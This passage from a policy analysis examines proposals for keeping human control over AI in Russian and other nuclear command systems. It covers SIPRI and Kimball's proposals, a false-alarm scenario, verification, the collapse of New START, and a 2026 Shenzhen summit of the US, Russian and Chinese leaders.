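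Su and colleagues at SIPRI, the Stockholm institute, prefer limits tied to particular systems. Under their two-tier proposal, all nuclear-armed states would accept the general principle of human control, then identify the command and delivery systems in which advanced AI worries them most and agree red lines for each. A rule about a specific system can avoid the argument over what counts as AI. For example, "no launch order leaves this command post unless two officers have turned their keys" applies to any software, old or new. The approach therefore answers Russia's complaint about terminology better than another attempt to define "meaningful human control" would.

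SIPRI's later study suggests an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an early red line. The ban might have to cover any platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons, because a state could otherwise relabel a nuclear drone as conventional. Su and colleagues call the ban an achievable near-term goal because they think no such weapon is in operation yet. But Russia is testing Poseidon, its nuclear-powered torpedo, and would have more to give up than any other state, so it seems unlikely to treat the ban as an easy first step.

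Saltini proposes a moratorium on putting high-risk models, particularly opaque ones such as large language models, into nuclear command systems. States would use a scoring system to decide which models counted as high-risk. The moratorium would address the risk of bad advice as well as automatic launch, but the five governments would have to agree on the scores and keep revising them as models changed.

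### Reporting to an expert body

In the July speech, Kimball also proposed that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts. The states would describe the AI tools in their command systems and what they had done to reduce the risks, and the group would consider whether further limits were necessary. In September, Kimball added that military officials should do the reporting and that independent auditors should check whether states followed best practice.

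Reports would let other governments compare one year's answers with the next and ask about anything vague or missing, which a one-off declaration does not allow. They would not stop a false alarm. Russia would probably find this the most demanding proposal, because it would have to tell foreigners things it has never told its own public. It also voted against General Assembly resolution 80/23, on which Kimball bases the idea.

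Outside researchers can do part of the work without government permission. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, used technical, media and industry reports to compare what AI does in the three countries' nuclear and related systems. The paper concluded that these functions offered a more comparable basis for confidence-building than official policies, which were often opaque or shifting. It did not cover Russia, but a similar study of Russian systems would give diplomats specific functions to ask about, even if Moscow never agreed to file a report.

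### A false alarm under two rules

Suppose Russia's warning centre relies on a model that combines satellite and radar data. During a crisis with NATO, sunlight reflecting off high clouds causes the satellites to give a false alarm, as it did in 1983, and the model reports with 98 per cent confidence that several American missiles are on their way. If they are real, the first could land within half an hour, and Russia's president may have less than ten minutes to decide how to respond.

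Under a joint declaration alone, Russia could still allow software that mistakes a reflection for an attack to send the alarm straight into the command network, prepare the forces for launch and recommend a response to the president. If the president approved that response, Russia would have started a nuclear war over a false alarm without breaking its promise, because a human made the decision.

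Under the separation rule, an officer at the warning centre has to assess an alarm and report it through a different system before anyone can prepare a launch. A software fault can no longer travel from the sensor to the missile by itself, and the officer has a chance to catch the error. Whether the officer catches it depends on what the screen shows. The Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, points out that Stanislav Petrov overrode his console in 1983 because he understood how the Oko satellites worked and knew that they could fail. An officer who sees only "98 per cent" has much less reason to object. If the officer passes the false warning on, the president receives it with slightly less time to question it.

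Separation therefore protects well against a launch by machine but only partly against a launch by a misled human. This is the strongest objection to "human in the loop" as a standard, since a person who merely approves a machine's recommendation can satisfy it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* describes a concern that the principle may be necessary but insufficient, because AI can make the information people rely on less trustworthy. Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, shares that concern and repeats his earlier warning about false confidence.

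Defenders of the principle can reply that it was only meant as a minimum. The rules for the people in the loop could also be improved. The warning centre could show officers the raw radar data separately from the model's conclusion and train them on the model's known errors. Training would have to guard against excessive distrust, because an officer who has learned to dismiss the model might dismiss its warning of a real attack. Shanahan has urged US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to assessments behind nuclear options, and Russia could adopt the same practice.

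Giving leaders more time to decide whether to retaliate would help most. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, so that a president could wait for confirmation of an attack. But that would require Russia to reconsider its option to launch on warning, a much bigger concession than accepting any rule about software.

### Verification and secrecy

Arms control inspectors can count missile silos and bombers, but AI may leave no visible trace on a weapon system, as Su and colleagues note. It is even harder to establish how much a model influenced a decision. Su and colleagues consider the access inspectors would need practically impossible to obtain, even between cooperating states. Kimball's physical separation would be easier to inspect than software, because inspectors could trace the cables. But they would learn only how the equipment was connected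 that day, and engineers could later add a link or change the software.

States have accepted unverifiable promises about nuclear forces before. In January 1994 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their countries' strategic missiles at each other. Neither side could check that the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The agreement was useful as a political signal but did little to constrain either side in a crisis. A declaration on AI would have much the same strengths and weaknesses.

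The 2021 commission defended unverifiable promises on the grounds that they remove a reason to automate. That argument works only if rivals believe each other, and the United States and Russia have little basis for that now. A better defence is that cheating would often be foolish, because a government that secretly let software launch its missiles would mainly increase its risk of destroying itself by accident, and a secret system cannot deter anyone. This defence is persuasive only up to a point, because the Soviet Union built Perimeter for fear of losing its leadership in a first strike and kept it secret anyway.

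Disclosure also carries a risk, because an adversary who knew which model interpreted Russia's radar data, and which objects confused it, could design decoys or corrupt the data. Su and colleagues expect audits of nuclear data to remain internal or involve at most a few close partners. Governments could limit their reports to procedures, such as which functions exclude AI, who must approve a warning and how often they test the software. Such reports would reveal little that an attacker could use, but they would not convince anyone who already suspected the government of lying.

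For the same reason, SIPRI's researchers propose that like-minded states first agree on common testing standards and later offer them to other nuclear powers. This is practical, but it would present Moscow with rules its rivals had written.

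## Why no agreement has been reached

Every proposal beyond a simple declaration assumes that American and Russian officials would meet regularly to define terms, compare reports and ask about anything unusual. They used to do this for missiles and bombers, but those arrangements have collapsed.

### The end of New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Verifying these limits took a lot of work. Each country could carry out up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and at a missile base its inspectors could pick one missile and count the warheads on it. Twice a year the two sides exchanged data on how many weapons they had and where. In between, they notified each other of changes, such as a new missile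 leaving the factory, and by early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 notifications. A Bilateral Consultative Commission of diplomats and technical specialists, which normally met twice a year, dealt with complaints.

The two countries paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia refused to let American inspectors back, complaining that Western travel restrictions kept its own inspectors at home. That November it called off a meeting of the commission shortly before it was due to start. On 21 February 2023 Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty. Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits and continue to announce its missile tests under a separate 1988 agreement. But it stopped supplying treaty data, and the United States responded by withholding most of its own.

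In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer covered only those limits and would not have brought back inspections or data exchanges. Trump told reporters that it sounded like a good idea, but the two governments never turned it into an agreement. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the world's two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century (Croucher 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

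New START never covered nuclear command and control. Warhead inspections at missile bases revealed nothing about the software in Russia's warning centre, and the treaty's commission had no mandate to ask about it. Reviving the treaty would therefore not settle anything about AI. The two countries did, however, lose the regular contact that the treaty provided. Under it, officers and technical experts on both sides knew their counterparts, had agreed on what words like "deployed" meant, and could raise suspicions at regular meetings. A new understanding on AI would need similar relationships, definitions and meetings, and officials would now have to build them from scratch.

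### The link to Ukraine

The obvious place to discuss AI was the strategic stability dialogue that Biden and Putin launched in June 2021. Strategic stability usually means that neither side has a strong reason to strike first. At their second meeting, that September, the delegations set up two working groups, one on future arms control and one on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The second group's title was broad enough to include AI in warning systems. But the delegations met only three times under Biden, and the United States broke off the dialogue after Russia invaded Ukraine, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

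The United States later tried to restart talks during the war. In a June 2023 speech, Jake Sullivan offered to discuss nuclear risks and a successor to New START without preconditions and without first resolving the two countries' other differences. He also suggested that the P5 work on keeping a "human in the loop" in nuclear command. Russia rejected the bilateral offer. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said in January 2024 that Moscow could not discuss strategic stability separately from the West's conduct over Ukraine, and accused Washington of wanting to inspect Russian nuclear sites while helping Ukraine fight Russia.

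Putin had made much the same argument when he suspended New START. In December 2022 Ukrainian drones had hit Engels, a base for Russia's strategic bombers, and Putin accused the West of helping with such attacks while demanding access to the same kind of site. He also said that future talks would have to take account of British and French nuclear weapons. Any government in Russia's position might worry about inspectors at a base under attack. That concern applies much less to a one-sentence promise about human control, which would not require access to bases.

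Refusing to talk also gives Russia leverage. Fear of nuclear escalation has at times made Western governments more cautious about arming Ukraine. Anything that made Russia's nuclear forces look safer would reduce that fear, so Moscow has a reason to withhold reassurance until it gets something in return. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's nuclear moment* (2026), Russia is calling for renewed talks on strategic stability but has made further progress on nuclear risks conditional on a change in American support for Ukraine.

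Russia told the UN in October 2025 that AI in nuclear systems was inseparable from strategic stability, which it had already said was inseparable from its wider dispute with the West. Together, these positions link AI to the war in Ukraine, although Russia has never publicly said that the war prevents it from promising human control. Russia's unilateral statement to NPT members in 2026 showed that it could separate the two issues whenever it chose.

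### The five-power route

In theory, the P5 process avoids the bilateral deadlock, because all five governments have kept attending. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) describes it as an informal dialogue, begun in 2010, in which the five explain their nuclear doctrines to one another. The meetings are infrequent and have never involved heads of state. Undersecretaries or deputy ministers sometimes attend, but some meetings include only technical experts. The process therefore suits a glossary better than a political commitment, since officials at this level can compare definitions but cannot change what their leaders are willing to promise.

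Officials from the five met most recently in New York in the week of 5 October 2026. Diplomats confirmed the meeting only anonymously, and a month later none of the governments had said what it covered or achieved. France holds the chair, and in April its foreign minister listed the subjects it wanted the five to discuss this year: strategic risks, a halt to producing fissile material for weapons, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and talks on strategic stability. The list did not name AI, though AI could come under strategic risks or the talks on strategic stability.

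The dispute over nuclear testing is probably using up much of the available goodwill. The United States accuses China of conducting a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020, which China denies, and says that Russia has also tested in secret. In the same week as the P5 meeting, Christopher Yeaw, the US assistant secretary of state for arms control, repeated both charges at a public event that several diplomats called "confrontational". Russia had already ruled out pursuing risk reduction through the P5.

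China objects to joining three-way nuclear arms control talks with the United States and Russia. In February 2026 its disarmament ambassador told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that it was "not fair, reasonable or realistic" to expect China to take part. Shen (2026), in *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, argued that China's arsenal was not on the same level as the largest ones, and that the countries with the largest arsenals should first make deep, verifiable and legally binding cuts. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have several thousand. A shared limit would either let China build up to the level of the other two or formally commit it to a smaller arsenal. Inspections would also be riskier for China, because a smaller force depends more on an enemy not knowing where its weapons are.

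None of this is a reason to reject a promise about human control. In the same speech, Shen called for international governance of military AI and invited the nuclear-weapon states to make a joint political statement against using nuclear weapons first. China evidently does not object to unverified declarations as such. But Beijing, too, links arms control to other disputes. It held arms control talks with Washington in November 2023 and then declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

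The NPT Review Conference offered a larger forum, but its members adopt a final document by consensus, so one government can block it. Russia did so in August 2022 over passages about Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had occupied. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. It failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). The United States and Russia had each described human involvement in their national reports, but the conference did not produce a shared position on it.

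### Shenzhen

For about a week in November 2026, it seemed the three largest nuclear powers might bypass these forums. China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, and Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov had said in September that Moscow did not rule out a meeting of Putin, Trump and Xi there (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Not Ruling Out Trilateral Meeting of Russian, U.S. and Chinese Leaders*, 2026).

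The United States, Russia and China disagreed about what to discuss. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, said Trump wanted to discuss nuclear weapons with the other two. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia was ready to talk about nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026).

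On 11 November the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that working-level negotiators from Russia, China and the United States had concentrated on subjects where agreement seemed possible, above all limits on AI in nuclear command and control. According to the Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026), which relays the report, they had largely dropped Ukraine and North Korea's nuclear weapons, partly because China preferred to leave Ukraine to Moscow and Washington, and North Korea's weapons to Pyongyang and Washington. The Russian state agency Sputnik, in *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026), adds from the same report that the negotiators had discussed a joint statement against nuclear war. The *Post*'s sources also said that Beijing saw progress on nuclear questions as a way to steady its relationship with the United States.

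The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met on 19 November for about 90 minutes. Their four-point declaration, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. They committed to reforming the United Nations, planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum products, and warned the International Criminal Court not to abuse its jurisdiction. In the fourth point, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and said their countries would "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation.

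None of the three governments appears to have explained the omission or confirmed on the record that AI was under negotiation. The newspaper's anonymous sources may therefore have overstated the importance of one item on a long list. But the sources were right about the statement against nuclear war and about Ukraine's absence from the text, which suggests they knew the talks reasonably well.

Timing could be a large part of the explanation. The negotiators could reuse the sentence about nuclear war, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed on in 1985 and the leaders of the P5 repeated in January 2022. A sentence on AI would have been new to at least one of the three, and the negotiators still had not settled it eight days before the summit. Russia might also have repeated its complaint that "human control" has no agreed meaning, which would fit its record, but there is no direct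 evidence that it did.

The day after the summit, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and he counted this among the trip's main achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). On its face, the understanding is wider than the Biden-Xi principle because it covers all military decisions, not only nuclear use. It is also vaguer, and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If Bessent's account is accurate, AI was probably not kept out of the declaration by a general objection in Washington or Beijing to promising human involvement. The obstacle would then have been Russia, the nuclear wording or the three-way format.

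Russian officials have since given different impressions of what comes next. On 20 November, Ryabkov said there were no grounds to say that a formal dialogue on nuclear arms control would begin, with the United States alone or with China as well. In a second Kommersant report, he said the leaders' meeting might bring a detailed discussion closer, but that it would be rash to reduce security to nuclear weapons when new kinds of weapons were appearing. Five days later, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on the summit's topics and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков: Россия, Китай и США продолжат обсуждать снижение ядерных рисков* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Moscow expects conversations but no negotiation. Croucher's criticism that the promised dialogue has no date, venue or agenda still seemed to hold in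 early December.

There was one small sign of movement from China. In his published remarks, Xi repeated that countries should eventually destroy all nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association noticed that he left out the usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China joins arms control. Xi was hosting, so he may have left it out simply to be polite to his guests.

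### Whether AI is the easier subject

People who want to start with AI can cite the Biden-Xi statement in Lima, which needed no treaty, no inspectors and no figures for either arsenal. Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI powered nukes*, notes that it followed months of reported Chinese resistance to any nuclear arms talks. Similarly, negotiators preparing for Shenzhen reportedly turned to AI because disarmament was too contentious. A promise of human control would not require China to accept a ceiling on its forces or Russia to admit inspectors to its bomber bases.

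Yet when the three presidents wanted a sentence that required nothing of them, they chose one from 1985. AI was evidently not the easiest subject even for a declaration, and it is harder for anything beyond one. After five decades of treaties, Americans and Russians know how to define a launcher, but they have no comparable vocabulary for a model that sorts radar tracks, and any limit on such a model would also be difficult to verify.

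The argument that AI is the easier subject is good for a pledge like the one in Lima, but poor for technical limits or regular reporting. Supporters of an early pledge hope it would lead to closer cooperation, but two years after the United States and China made theirs in 2024, the known result is another broad principle that neither country has explained. The order of talks matters because a working channel for strategic stability might help progress on AI more than an AI pledge would help strategic stability.

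### Seeking a pledge during the war

Opponents of approaching Moscow have a strong recent reason to doubt Russian pledges. On 3 January 2022, Putin endorsed a joint statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He invaded Ukraine 52 days later and soon began hinting at nuclear use. Ukrainians can also cite the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders as Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. A government with this record might make a pledge on AI only for the publicity.

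The Shenzhen summit strengthened this objection. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, said that Putin "gained credibility and escape from pariah status", according to AsiaOne's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026). The summit's declaration also included a rebuke to the International Criminal Court, which has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over the deportation of Ukrainian children. If the declaration had covered AI, Trump would have obtained an unverifiable promise on human control in a document that also served Putin's personal interests.

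Trump answered in his opening remarks that "No peace was ever forged by declining opportunities for engagement." Cold War history offers him some support, since governments often opposed an adversary's war and still reduced the risk of a nuclear one. In May 1972 Richard Nixon signed the first strategic arms agreements in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnam's harbours, where Soviet ships were delivering supplies. The Soviet leaders went ahead although the United States was bombing their ally. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay ratifying the next arms treaty, but both countries largely observed its limits for several years.

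The war also makes the risk more urgent, because Russian officers may have to interpret ambiguous data about their own nuclear forces during a Ukrainian drone attack. Waiting for peace would mean going without safeguards when officers are most likely to believe a false alarm. But this urgency calls for safeguards stronger than a promise alone.

Whether a Russian pledge is worth seeking depends largely on how the other side asks and what it offers. A presidential summit gives Putin prestige whatever the communiqué contains. Technical officials could instead work on definitions in the P5 process without publicity, and Russia could put its existing NPT statement into a joint text without sanctions relief. On those terms a pledge seems worth having, though its value would be modest. If Moscow wanted less Western support for Ukraine in return, that would be far too large a concession for a promise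 it could break without anyone noticing.
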